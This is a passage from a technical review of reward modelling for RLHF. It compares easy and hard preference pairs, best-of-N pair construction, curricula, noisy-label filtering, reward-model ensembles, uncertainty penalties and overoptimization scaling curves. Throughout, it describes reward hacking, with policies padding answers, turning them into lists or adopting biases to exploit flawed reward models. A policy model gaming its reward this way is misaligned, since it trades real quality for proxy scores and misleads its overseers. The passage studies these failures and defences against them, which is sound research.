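| Wibisono and colleagues | Oracle's reward gap | Reward models | Easiest 20% compared with all pairs | Easy pairs better, especially for small models |
| Lin, Lu and colleagues | Size of a first reward model's gap | Reward models of 3B and 7B, then PPO | 40–100% of about 120,000 pairs | Easiest 40–60% best |
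| Qi and colleagues | Gap implied by a DPO-trained model | Reward model of 2B | 10% of 61,000–385,000 pairs | Hard pairs better than random ones, but usually worse than all pairs |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Oracle's reward gap | Policies, with DPO and GRPO | Easiest 20% compared with all pairs | Easy pairs better |
| Lin, Lu and colleagues | Gap implied by a DPO-trained model | 7B policy, with DPO | Subsets of HH-RLHF | Easiest 60% best |
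| Qi and colleagues | Gap implied by a DPO-trained model | 8B policy, with DPO | 10% of 61,000–385,000 pairs | Hard pairs about as good as all pairs, or better |
| Gao, Li and colleagues | Loss on held-out pairs | Policies of 3B to 14B, with DPO | 7,000 and 61,000 pairs | Hardest 19–50% harmful |
| Xiao and colleagues | Distance between ArmoRM scores | Policies of 7B and 8B, with DPO | 200 responses per prompt | Large gaps best, but not the largest |
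| Pang and colleagues | Difference in ratings | 8B policy, with DPO | 5,000 pairs per level of difficulty | Easiest pairs best |

### Results for reward models

Wibisono and colleagues used an oracle to separate difficulty from other differences between pairs. They found that easier pairs were consistently better, even when their estimates of the reward were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or outperformed training on the full dataset. This is good evidence that easy pairs don't generally make poor training data, but weaker evidence about exploitability, because good performance after training doesn't show what further optimisation would do.

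Lin, Lu and colleagues trained policies with PPO against reward models trained on different shares of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 then compared the policies' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. The best Llama 2 policy trained on easy pairs won 89.8% of comparisons. The policy trained on all pairs won 80.1%, and the best one trained on a random subset won 80.5%. Easy pairs also did best with the other two base models. The results for easy and random selection are each the best over several subset sizes, which biases both upward.

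The easy pairs were also cleaner. GPT-4 judged 512 of the training pairs twelve times each. It agreed with 83% of the original labels in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but with fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest gaps. Reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps ranked fewer than 50% of test pairs correctly. Selecting easy pairs may therefore help largely because it removes wrong labels.

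Selection hardly changed the reward models' accuracy on test pairs, but it raised what Lin, Lu and colleagues call calibrated accuracy. This is the average probability that the reward model gives to the response labelled as better, so it can rise just because the scores spread out. The easy pairs seem to have made the reward models more confident without making them much more accurate, as the case against clean and easy data predicts. Yet the policies trained with these reward models were better. Part of their advantage could come from the larger scores, which weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward at a fixed β.

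Performance fell again when they kept less than about half the pairs. They suggest that the reward model then learns an oversimplified preference. That would fit a reliance on crude cues, but the smaller dataset could also explain the drop. They also tested their reward models for a preference for sycophantic answers and other undesirable behaviour. Results varied a lot with subset size, but overall, models trained on easy pairs showed less of this preference than those trained on random pairs. The study reports one final win rate per policy, so it doesn't show whether gold reward would have peaked earlier with easy pairs.

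Qi and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on the hardest 10% of each of four datasets, and it scored higher on RewardBench than a model trained on a random 10% every time. It also scored higher than a model trained on a 10% subset that they chose with Gao, Li and colleagues' method, which keeps easy pairs. But the model trained on the easy subset also scored higher than the one trained on a random subset on all four datasets.

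Training on all pairs still produced the best of the three reward models on three of the four datasets. On Skywork, the overall score was 78.1% with all pairs and 75.9% with the hardest 10%. The hard pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions from 68.9% to 77.9%, but lowered accuracy on reasoning from 83.5% to 61.4%. No policy was trained against these reward models, so their resistance to optimisation is unknown.

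### Results for direct preference optimization

DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs, so hard pairs can do damage unrelated to a reward model's scores. Pang and colleagues describe one such problem, likelihood displacement, which is common when the two responses in a pair are similar. Training lowers the probability of both responses, but the loss still falls as long as the rejected response's probability drops more than the preferred one's.

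Gao, Li and colleagues give the fullest account of difficulty in DPO. They first showed that models of different sizes and families learn pairs in much the same order, even when they train on different data. They then trained four policies of 7 to 9 billion parameters on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on the easy pairs alone. Training on the easy pairs alone produced the best policies, and it worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

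They attribute the harm from hard pairs to limited model capacity. On a dataset of 7,000 pairs, a 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64%, while a 14-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 81%. They also tested whether hard pairs are simply mislabelled, by reversing the labels of the hardest 40%. This didn't help, so they conclude that label errors are not the main cause. The test is not decisive, because if 30% of those labels were wrong, for example, reversing all of them would make 70% wrong.

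Gao, Li and colleagues tracked the win rate throughout training, which most of these studies did not do. When they ordered the pairs from easy to hard, the win rate rose, then fell when training reached the hardest pairs. This resembles overoptimization, but the training data changed along the way, so the result doesn't show what happens when optimization continues against a fixed reward.

Xiao and colleagues varied the gap more systematically. They picked seven responses to each prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the average score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained four language models on each of the 21 possible pairings, making 84 policies. The best results usually came from pairing a response two standard deviations above the average with one two standard deviations below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-controlled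 win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest, the usual practice, gave about 3 points less. Pairing responses one and two standard deviations above the average gave 34.6%.

The widest pairs had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. That would be consistent with the model relying on a crude cue, because the worst of 200 responses may be broken or off-topic, and a model can reject such text without learning much about quality. The narrow pairs have a different problem, because their rejected response is better than average and DPO makes it less likely. The experiment therefore changes the quality of the rejected response along with the gap.

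Pang and colleagues also found that DPO works worse as pairs get harder, so they used the hard pairs differently. They first trained with DPO on the easy pairs, from easiest to hardest, and then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the policy the preferred responses from the 7,387 hardest pairs. With Llama-3-8B, this method had a length-corrected win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for standard DPO, but it did worse on the Arena-Hard benchmark, at 16.6% compared with 20.4%.

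Dropping the hard pairs gave a smaller gain on AlpacaEval 2 than supervised fine-tuning on their preferred responses, so those responses were useful. But supervised fine-tuning ignores the rejected responses, so the result doesn't show that the comparisons were useful. When Pang and colleagues moved half the dataset to supervised fine-tuning, the win rate fell to 3.8%. A reward model learns only from comparisons, so this remedy has no direct counterpart there. The closest equivalent would be labeling the hard pairs as ties.

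### Why the results conflict

Different measures of difficulty explain less of the conflict than one might expect. Gao, Li and colleagues rank pairs by the DPO loss, while Qi and colleagues rank them by the implied gap. Because the loss falls as the gap rises, the two rankings are the same apart from the models used to compute them, yet one study discards the pairs that the other keeps.

Label errors explain more. In the earlier dataset of easy and hard pairs, annotators mislabel 21%. If a perfect judge measured how far the response labelled better is ahead of the other, the result would be negative for every mislabelled pair and positive for every correctly labelled one. The hardest 10% by Qi and colleagues' measure would therefore all be mislabelled, and a reward model trained on them would learn the reverse of what people want. Similarly, when ten reward models voted on preference strength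 in HH-RLHF, the weakest pairs proved to be mostly mislabelled.

Qi and colleagues' hard pairs produced good reward models, so most of those labels must have been right. In many of these pairs, the selecting model was probably wrong and the label was right. Such a pair is hard for that model, even though the two responses may differ greatly in quality. Selecting hard pairs in this way works only when the labels are more reliable than the selecting model. This can't be the whole explanation, since Qi and colleagues also report competitive results on HH-RLHF.

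Low capacity has a similar effect to noise. If a small model can't detect the difference between two responses, even a correct label is effectively random for that model, which can fit it only by memorising the pair or using an accidental feature. This would explain why Gao, Li and colleagues couldn't repair hard pairs by reversing their labels, and why Wibisono and colleagues found the largest benefit from easy pairs in small models. But Qi and colleagues' reward model had only 2 billion parameters and still benefited from hard pairs, so size alone doesn't determine which pairs to keep.

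Results can also depend on details of training. Gao, Li and colleagues found large gains from their method with other models, but when Pang and colleagues ran it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they got a length-corrected win rate of 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for standard DPO.

### Building easy pairs from best-of-N samples

Developers can also generate easy pairs instead of selecting them from existing ones. They sample N responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either the worst response or a random one from the rest. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs.

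Their simplest case pairs the best of N with a fresh response to the same prompt. If no two responses have exactly the same reward, the fresh one is better with probability $1/(N+1)$, so a larger N makes the pairs both easier and cleaner. Let $F$ be the share of ordinary responses that a given response beats. For rewards on a continuous scale, the predicted gap between responses $y$ and $y'$ is then

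$$\Delta = (N-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}.$$

The order of the responses is correct, but the size of the gap depends on N and their ranks, not on how much better one response is than the other. The table shows this for responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles. It also gives the average quality gap, in standard deviations, for the two practical versions, assuming rewards are normally distributed.

| N | Quality gap, best and random | Quality gap, best and worst | Predicted gap, 90th and 50th percentiles |
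|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 8.8 |

A developer who raises N from 2 to 16 therefore multiplies this predicted gap by 15, although the two responses haven't changed. With the same β, a policy trained on these scores would move much further from its starting point. In the practical versions, both responses come from the same N samples, so a perfect judge never mislabels a pair, and the scores can again grow without limit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores are bounded, the predicted gaps approach those of the simple case as N increases.

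Wider gaps help because a reward model can make larger errors and still order a pair correctly. But the comparisons become less varied as N grows, since most involve the very best responses and few are between two middling ones. Pukdee and colleagues call this coverage connectivity, and show that it can shrink exponentially with N while the gaps grow only in proportion to N.

In a synthetic test, large N gave better accuracy with few training pairs, but N = 2 did at least as well from about 8,000 pairs onwards. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10% more accurate than N = 8. In a second test, which used real prompts and a strong reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The advantage of large N faded as the number of pairs grew, but it never became a disadvantage in this test.

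The judge's labels were correct by construction at every N, so this is a useful test of easy pairs with clean labels. Making the pairs easier helped when there were few of them and otherwise made little difference. However, the researchers trained only a final layer on top of a frozen language model and measured accuracy without optimising a policy.

The choice of rejected response may affect exploitability more than N does. When responses are paired at random, both are in the policy's top 1% in 1 of 10,000 pairs. Pairing the best of 16 with a random one of the rest raises this to about 8 in 10,000, because the best response is often excellent and the other occasionally is too. Pairing the best with the worst almost never puts two such responses together. Both methods make pairs easier on average, but only the second removes direct evidence about how to rank excellent responses.

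The judge is usually a reward model that makes errors. Choosing the highest-scoring of many responses also selects for those errors, as best-of-N does when optimising a policy. The true gap is therefore smaller than the gap in the judge's scores, which could be another reason the pairs with the widest gaps weren't the best in Xiao and colleagues' experiment.

### Training in stages from easy to hard

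A curriculum uses both easy and hard pairs but presents the easy ones first. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, applied this to reward models trained on labels from AI instead of people. They created difficulty through the way they generated responses, in four stages with a quarter of the prompts each:

1. pairs in which a prompt asks the model for a good response and another asks for a bad one;
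2. an ordinary response paired with a deliberately bad one;
3. a deliberately good response paired with an ordinary one;
4. two ordinary responses, with a 70-billion-parameter language model choosing the better one.

Only the last stage needs a judge, because the instructions determine the labels in the others. Those labels contain some noise. When GPT-4o checked the second and third stages, it preferred the response labeled worse in 11–15% of pairs from the smallest model, Gemma 2B, and in 1–3% from the largest, Qwen2.5-32B.

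They trained a policy with PPO against each reward model, and GPT-4o compared each trained policy's answers with those from before training. The table gives win rates for harmlessness.

| Training of the reward model | Gemma, 2B | Llama 3, 8B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs only (as in stage 1) | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Hard pairs only (as in stage 4) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| All four stages, easy to hard | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
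| The same stages in shuffled order | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| The same stages, hard to easy | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| A gradual shift from stage 1 pairs to stage 4 pairs | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Training on the same data in reverse order produced a policy no better than training on easy or hard pairs alone, and shuffling the stages produced little or no improvement. In both controls, the reward model still trains on one kind of pair at a time, so whichever stage comes last may have too much influence. Neither control mixes all the pairs together, as ordinary training would. The comparison shows that a bad order does harm, but it probably overstates how much a good order improves on mixing the pairs.

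Lin, Li and colleagues separated the effect of order from that of mixture more fairly in another set of runs. They sorted the hard pairs alone by three measures of difficulty. For Gemma, sorting raised the harmlessness win rate from 0.83 to between 0.86 and 0.90. For Llama, it changed the rate from 0.88 to between 0.85 and 0.90, so sorting sometimes hurt. Replacing the hard pairs with the full mixture, sorted in the same ways, added between 1 and 4 points for all three models. The benefit of the mixture was smaller but more consistent than that of sorting, which depended on the model and the measure.

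The easy-only result may also reflect how the easy pairs were written. A model told to write a bad answer may leave traces of that instruction, such as exaggerated rudeness that ordinary bad answers don't have. A reward model can then tell the two answers apart by recognising these traces. Later stages would correct this because they use ordinary responses, which don't contain the traces. This would explain why easy pairs work well at the start of training but poorly as the whole curriculum. The study did not test this explanation.

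Cleaner labels also helped with hard pairs, where Gemma's harmlessness win rate was 0.83, compared with 0.79 under an older labelling method. The curriculum also preserved the policies' general abilities better. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Gemma scored 42.3% before training, 40.8% after training against the reward model trained only on hard pairs, and 42.8% after training against the one trained with the curriculum. The curriculum may therefore have reduced the damage from optimisation, but Lin, Li and colleagues did not measure how gold reward changed as optimisation increased.

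### Filtering out suspect pairs during training

Hard pairs contain most of the wrong labels, so a method that filters out wrong labels tends to keep easy pairs. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) recorded how well a reward model fitted each pair in HH-RLHF during training. In one pair whose loss stayed high, the user asks for a good place to hide evidence, and the label favours the reply that gives advice over the one that refuses. They then trained reward models on different halves of the data. The reward model trained on the half with consistently low loss led to a better policy than one trained on the full dataset.

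Collaborative Reward Modeling trains two reward models together. In each batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels best match its own scores, and the other model trains on them. This exchange makes it harder for a model to reinforce its own mistakes. The method discards a share of each batch equal to the estimated flip rate, so at 40% noise it discards 40% of the pairs. It also sorts the pairs from easy to hard before each pass through the data.

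With 40% of labels flipped, this raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy from 63.4% to 68.2%. With no added flips, it rose from 72.4% to 76.9%. The largest gain at 40% noise was on RewardBench after training on HH-RLHF, where accuracy rose from 64.4% to 74.4%. In that setting, accuracy on reasoning rose from 72.5% to 86.2%, but accuracy on the difficult chat questions fell from 44.1% to 34.9%.

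Qi and colleagues found the reverse when they kept only hard pairs, which improved accuracy on the difficult chat questions and reduced it on reasoning. Together, the two results suggest that easy pairs can make a reward model rely more on misleading cues even as its overall accuracy improves. However, after training on UltraFeedback with no added flips, Collaborative Reward Modeling slightly improved accuracy on the difficult chat questions.

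Filtering also improved the policies. With no added flips, a policy trained with PPO against the filtered reward model won 44% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost 14%, while a policy trained against the standard reward model won 32% and lost 25%. At 40% noise, the only policies tested were trained with DPO, and filtering raised their win rate on helpfulness from 70% to 80%. These results, too, come from a single stopping point.

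Zhang, Jing and colleagues did track gold reward in a separate experiment, but it varied label noise rather than difficulty. They trained one 3-billion-parameter proxy without added label errors and another with 30% of labels flipped, then optimised a policy against each with PPO and used another reward model as the gold standard. Gold reward kept rising with the cleaner proxy but declined later in training with the noisy one. On helpfulness, the final policy trained against the cleaner proxy won 74.3% of comparisons, and the one trained against the noisy proxy won 48.7%.

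The policy trained against the noisy proxy also moved further from its starting point. Flipped labels should shrink the predicted gaps, which would strengthen the KL penalty and keep the policy closer. But the noisy proxy may have given very high scores to a few unusual responses, which the policy then learned to produce. The proxy trained on cleaner labels was less exploitable over the range tested.

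## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties under clean and noisy labels

A reward model can ruin a policy by scoring a few responses too highly. One defence is to train an ensemble of reward models that differ only in their random seed and combine their scores, because an error that one model makes by accident may not appear in the others. This works only if the models make different errors, so experiments with ensembles also give evidence about the kinds of error that clean and noisy labels cause.

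### Combining several reward models

Three rules for combining the scores are common:

- take the mean;
- take the minimum, so that a response scores highly only if every member scores it highly;
- take the mean and subtract a multiple λ of the variance between members.

Suppose five reward models score a good answer and two pieces of padded nonsense. One model badly overrates the first piece of nonsense, and all five overrate the second.

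| | Good answer | Nonsense that one model overrates | Nonsense that all five overrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five scores | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 12 | 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Minimum | 1.8 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.99 | −9.1 | 3.99 |

The mean ranks both pieces of nonsense above the good answer. Averaging divides one model's error by five, which would have been enough if the mistaken score had been 6 instead of 12. The minimum and the variance penalty rank only the second piece of nonsense above the good answer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) shows a real case of each kind. In one, a single reward model gave a high score to an off-topic reply. In the other, every reward model gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the user.

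The two conservative rules make sense only if the members' scores are comparable. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predicted gaps, but it can make its score the lowest every time. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the training loss that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero. The variance penalty also depends on the size of the scores, because doubling them all doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. If cleaner labels enlarge the scores, a developer may therefore strengthen the penalty unintentionally.

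### Shared and independent errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can help. Suppose each member's error on a response is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for every member, and an independent part. With $J$ members, the variance of the mean's error is

$$\text{shared variance} + \frac{\text{independent variance}}{J},$$

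while the average disagreement, measured as the variance between members, is

$$\frac{J-1}{J}\cdot\text{independent variance}.$$

If the shared and independent parts of each member's error both have a variance of 1, the average of five members has an error variance of 1.2 and their disagreement is 0.8. If the shared part has a variance of 1.9 and the independent part 0.1, the error variance rises to 1.92 and the disagreement drops to 0.08. The second ensemble is less reliable, even though its members agree more closely. Adding members cannot bring its error variance below 1.9.

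No calculation on the ensemble's scores can detect an error that all its members share. If a response were worse by some amount and every member overrated it by that much more, the scores would be the same. Detecting a shared error requires outside information, such as human judgements or a program that checks the answer.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four. In another test, they used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, about 3 percentage points above the single-model average. Selecting by the minimum score and selecting with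 a variance penalty both gave 10.8%, but the difference from the mean is well within the uncertainty.

### The same optimisation with clean and flipped labels

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared optimisation against reward models trained on clean and noisy labels, three years before the comparison by Aouad and colleagues. They drew two responses to each of 46,000 prompts from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and labelled them with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, then made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped. They trained five reward models on each version, mostly of 44 million parameters, which differed in data order and the final layer's initial weights. They then optimised with best-of-N up to N = 12,500 and with 3,000 steps of PPO.

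Single reward models were more exploitable when trained with flipped labels. With clean labels, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe under best-of-N, so they flipped labels in some experiments to make it visible. Some clean-label models did overoptimize when tested individually. Validation loss didn't predict which ones would, since the model with the highest loss didn't overoptimize and others with lower losses did. Models trained on identical data can evidently differ in exploitability because of the random seed alone.

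This is one of the few direct tests of whether clean labels make a reward model more exploitable, and they made it less exploitable. The best-of-N test by Khalaf and colleagues followed the same set-up and had the same result. Both tests are limited by their use of small reward models, several passes over the data and pairs from a single policy. Neither study tests the effect of easy pairs, because the pairs were the same in the clean and noisy conditions.

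Under best-of-N, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when labels were flipped. Ensembles that used the minimum score or penalised variance didn't overoptimise in either condition. Those that used the mean score overoptimised only with flipped labels, presumably because some members gave very high scores to responses that the others scored normally.

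The two percentages exaggerate the contrast between clean and noisy labels. The zero point of a gold reward is arbitrary, and flipped labels lower the baseline score, so the same gain becomes a larger percentage. For example, a gain of 0.3 is 30% of 1.0 but 75% of 0.4. Win rates avoid this problem. With the variance penalty, the ensemble's choice beat a single model's choice on 57.2% of prompts with clean labels and on 58.2% with flipped ones. But win rates don't measure the size of each win, so they could hide a few very bad failures by single models trained on flipped labels.

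Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model trained on flipped labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final gold reward was considerably lower. The ensembles kept their advantage with 35% of the labels flipped, and also in PPO runs extended to 10,000 steps with 25% flipped. Ensembles of four worked about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three worked noticeably worse.

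In the sample answers, the ensembles reduced repetition but did not prevent factual errors. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub for many airlines. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty repeated themselves much less, but one put the airport 43 miles from the city and the other put it 70 miles away, when the true distance is about 14. Reward models of 44 million parameters probably can't judge such a distance, even in an ensemble of five.

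Coste and colleagues also measured the variance between ensemble members during PPO. With clean labels, it started low and nearly tripled when the policy optimised their mean score, but rose only slightly under the variance penalty. With flipped labels, it started much higher, grew about 2.5 times under the mean and rose by about 20% under the penalty. Clean labels tend to enlarge scores, which alone would increase the variance, so the low starting value suggests that members trained on clean labels agree closely. Close agreement makes the variance penalty smaller. This is harmless if the members agree because they are right, but it removes the protection if they have all learned the same shortcut.

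### Members with different pretraining

The five members in that experiment all started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether this limits an ensemble. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The tasks included summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, with labels from human annotators.

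The resulting 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but they disagreed about which response was best. When two of the largest models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% of the time if they didn't. The model that chose a summary gave it an average score of 2.88, while models with the same pretraining gave it 2.63 and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. Models with the same pretraining therefore share some errors that differently pretrained models don't, and changing only the fine-tuning seed doesn't reveal those errors.

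Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also gave better results. In the best-of-64 test, the summaries a single reward model chose beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3% if they shared their pretraining and to 90.0% if they didn't. Reinforcement learning optimized more strongly against the reward models. The table shows its results with the smallest reward models, as scored by a larger one trained on the same human labels.

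| KL coefficient | Single model | Mean of five, same pretraining | Mean of five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

As the penalty weakens, the score rises and then falls in every column. Different pretraining delays and reduces the fall but doesn't prevent it. With the largest reward models, the scores for summaries were still rising at the weakest penalty. The evaluator may not have detected some of the damage, because it was trained on the same labels. When Eisenstein and colleagues compared the responses using PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those labels, they found more cases in which heavier optimisation lowered the win rate.

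They also identified several habits that every member of an ensemble rewarded. Summaries of Reddit posts roughly doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original. About half of the assistant's answers turned into lists. On a third task, in which reward models checked summaries for factual consistency, the summaries became short and vague and contained fewer numbers. In the training data, the preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more, so the labels favoured both habits a little and optimisation amplified them. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers, so the members must have learned to favour them less directly, perhaps through pretraining or through features that often accompany lists.

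### Shortcuts that every member learns

Easy pairs could produce shared errors in the same way. In the earlier two-feature example, training on clean, easy pairs gave length a weight of 0.81. With that weight, a unit of padding raised the proxy reward by 0.21 while lowering quality by 0.2. Changing the random seed hardly changes the weight, so five models trained on the same pairs would all reward padding. Their scores would barely differ, so a penalty based on disagreement would have little effect.

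Now suppose each model trains on its own sample of pairs, and the length weights vary around 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With λ = 0.5, adding $n$ units of padding changes the penalised reward by

$$0.21\,n - 0.5\,(0.05\,n)^2.$$

This keeps rising until $n$ reaches 84, by which point quality has fallen by almost 17 units. With four times as many pairs, the length weights would vary half as much, and padding would be rewarded until $n$ reached 336. More data of the same kind makes the ensemble members agree more closely on the same mistake, so the penalty protects less against it.

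Disagreement between ensemble members should therefore reveal accidental errors, such as those from memorising flipped labels, better than it reveals a shortcut that every member learns from easy pairs. This is an inference, as I know of no study that compared disagreement about optimised responses in an ensemble trained on easy pairs and one trained on hard pairs.

The closest evidence comes from the ten reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF. They sorted the training pairs into 20 groups by average predicted gap and calculated the standard deviation between the ten models in each group. It was lowest in the middle groups and rose at both ends. Their examples suggest that disagreement does not identify easy pairs, despite this pattern.

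| Training pair | Average predicted gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to give out a singer's home address, or providing one | 9.16 | 0.99 |
| Two similar questions about a user's running plans | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| The mislabelled pair about studying for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 |

On the first pair, the models differ slightly in how much higher they score the refusal, but its average lead is nine times the standard deviation. On the second, they differ on which response scores higher. The easy pair has a larger standard deviation mainly because its scores are larger, rather than because its ranking is uncertain. On the third pair, the models consistently rank the responses against the incorrect label, so a label error that they haven't learned doesn't produce much disagreement either. These are all training pairs, and disagreement could follow a different pattern on the unusual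 responses that optimisation produces.

Random label errors can also strengthen a shortcut that ensemble members share. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that, for reward models trained on HH-RLHF, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.39 with half swapped at random. Labels swapped half the time contain no information about length, so they can't have taught the models to prefer it. More likely, the swaps kept the models from learning about quality, which made an existing preference for length more prominent. If several ensemble members start from the same pretrained model, they could all inherit that preference.

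*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a failure of this kind under optimisation. The data had led the reward models to score biased responses above unbiased ones. One of the methods it tested, WARM, averages the weights of several reward models that start from the same model but train with different settings. PPO reached a policy that gave only biased responses sooner with WARM than with the two other methods, and that policy's win rate then exceeded 0.9. The other two methods slowed the growth of the bias, but their policies improved less, with win rates of 0.64 and 0.70.

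### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Training five reward models takes a lot of compute, so newer methods try to estimate uncertainty from one. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a model that outputs a distribution of possible rewards and derives a cautious score from it. If the distribution is normal, the standard way of guarding against errors in it gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance, the same formula that ensembles use. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead trains the model to predict several quantiles of the reward and uses the width of the resulting interval to stabilise GRPO.

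*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tested a single-model penalty under PPO. With a suitable penalty weight, training stayed stable longer than with the competing methods and reached the best final performance.

Clean labels may make some uncertainty estimates less useful. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that models that predict a mean and a variance capture the noise in the labels. If the labels always favor the better response, there is no such noise, and the model would probably predict low uncertainty even for responses that it scores wrongly. Disagreement between annotators would help the model learn when to predict higher uncertainty, but only for responses like those they compared.

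Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to change which features the reward model uses. Their reward is a weighted sum of about a thousand non-negative factors that describe the response, with non-negative weights that are the same for all responses. During training, the factors and weights are random variables, and the loss penalises moving them far from a prior that favours small values. This is meant to switch off most factors, so that weak spurious features no longer add up to a large reward. Unlike a disagreement penalty, this could in principle remove a shortcut that every ordinary reward model learns.

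The table shows accuracy on RewardBench after training on 40,000 pairs. The ensemble averages three standard reward models.

| Base model and labels | Standard | Ensemble | Non-negative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B, original labels | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemma, 2B, 25% flipped | 61.1% | – | 67.6% |
| Gemma 2, 2B, original labels | 75.7% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| Gemma 2, 2B, 25% flipped | 67.5% | – | 80.6% |

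On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the worse response is longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 with the standard model to 0.12, but accuracy rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%. The model still usually scored the worse response higher, so it was probably relying on other cues, such as formatting, instead of length.

Duan and colleagues also tested the model under best-of-N optimisation, up to N = 405, with a separate gold model. With Gemma 2, the standard reward model showed reward hacking as N grew, while the gold rewards for the non-negative model's choices stayed in line with the scores that model gave them. This is good evidence that a single reward model can be made less exploitable without changing its data. However, the test included neither the ensemble nor flipped labels, so it doesn't show which defence works better or whether the benefit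 depends on how clean the labels are. When a policy was trained with PPO against a larger version of the model, GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to the original policy's 50% of the time and the original's 22% of the time. That comparison didn't include a policy trained against a standard reward model, so any decent reward model might have produced the same improvement.

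## Larger reward models and more comparisons

When the members of an ensemble train on the same pairs, they can all learn the same shortcut. A larger network might learn more than the shortcut, and a larger dataset might contain more pairs on which the shortcut fails.

### Two curves for the rise and fall of gold reward

The gold-and-proxy experiment by Gao and colleagues measured how exploitability changes with the size of the reward model. They kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, and varied only the size of the proxy. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gold reward, measured from its starting value, closely followed

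$$R = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d)$$

under best-of-N and

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \gamma\log d)$$

under reinforcement learning, with different coefficients for the two methods. A larger α makes gold reward rise faster, and a larger γ makes it turn down sooner. (The paper writes β for γ.)

Under best-of-N, gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\gamma$. A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\gamma$ as the maximum reward. Going a distance δ past the peak lowers gold reward by $\gamma\delta^2$. Under reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$, where it equals γ times that distance. The table shows the effect of reducing γ by a fifth, using invented coefficients with α = 1.

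| Optimiser | γ | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-N | 0.16 | 9.8 | 1.56 |
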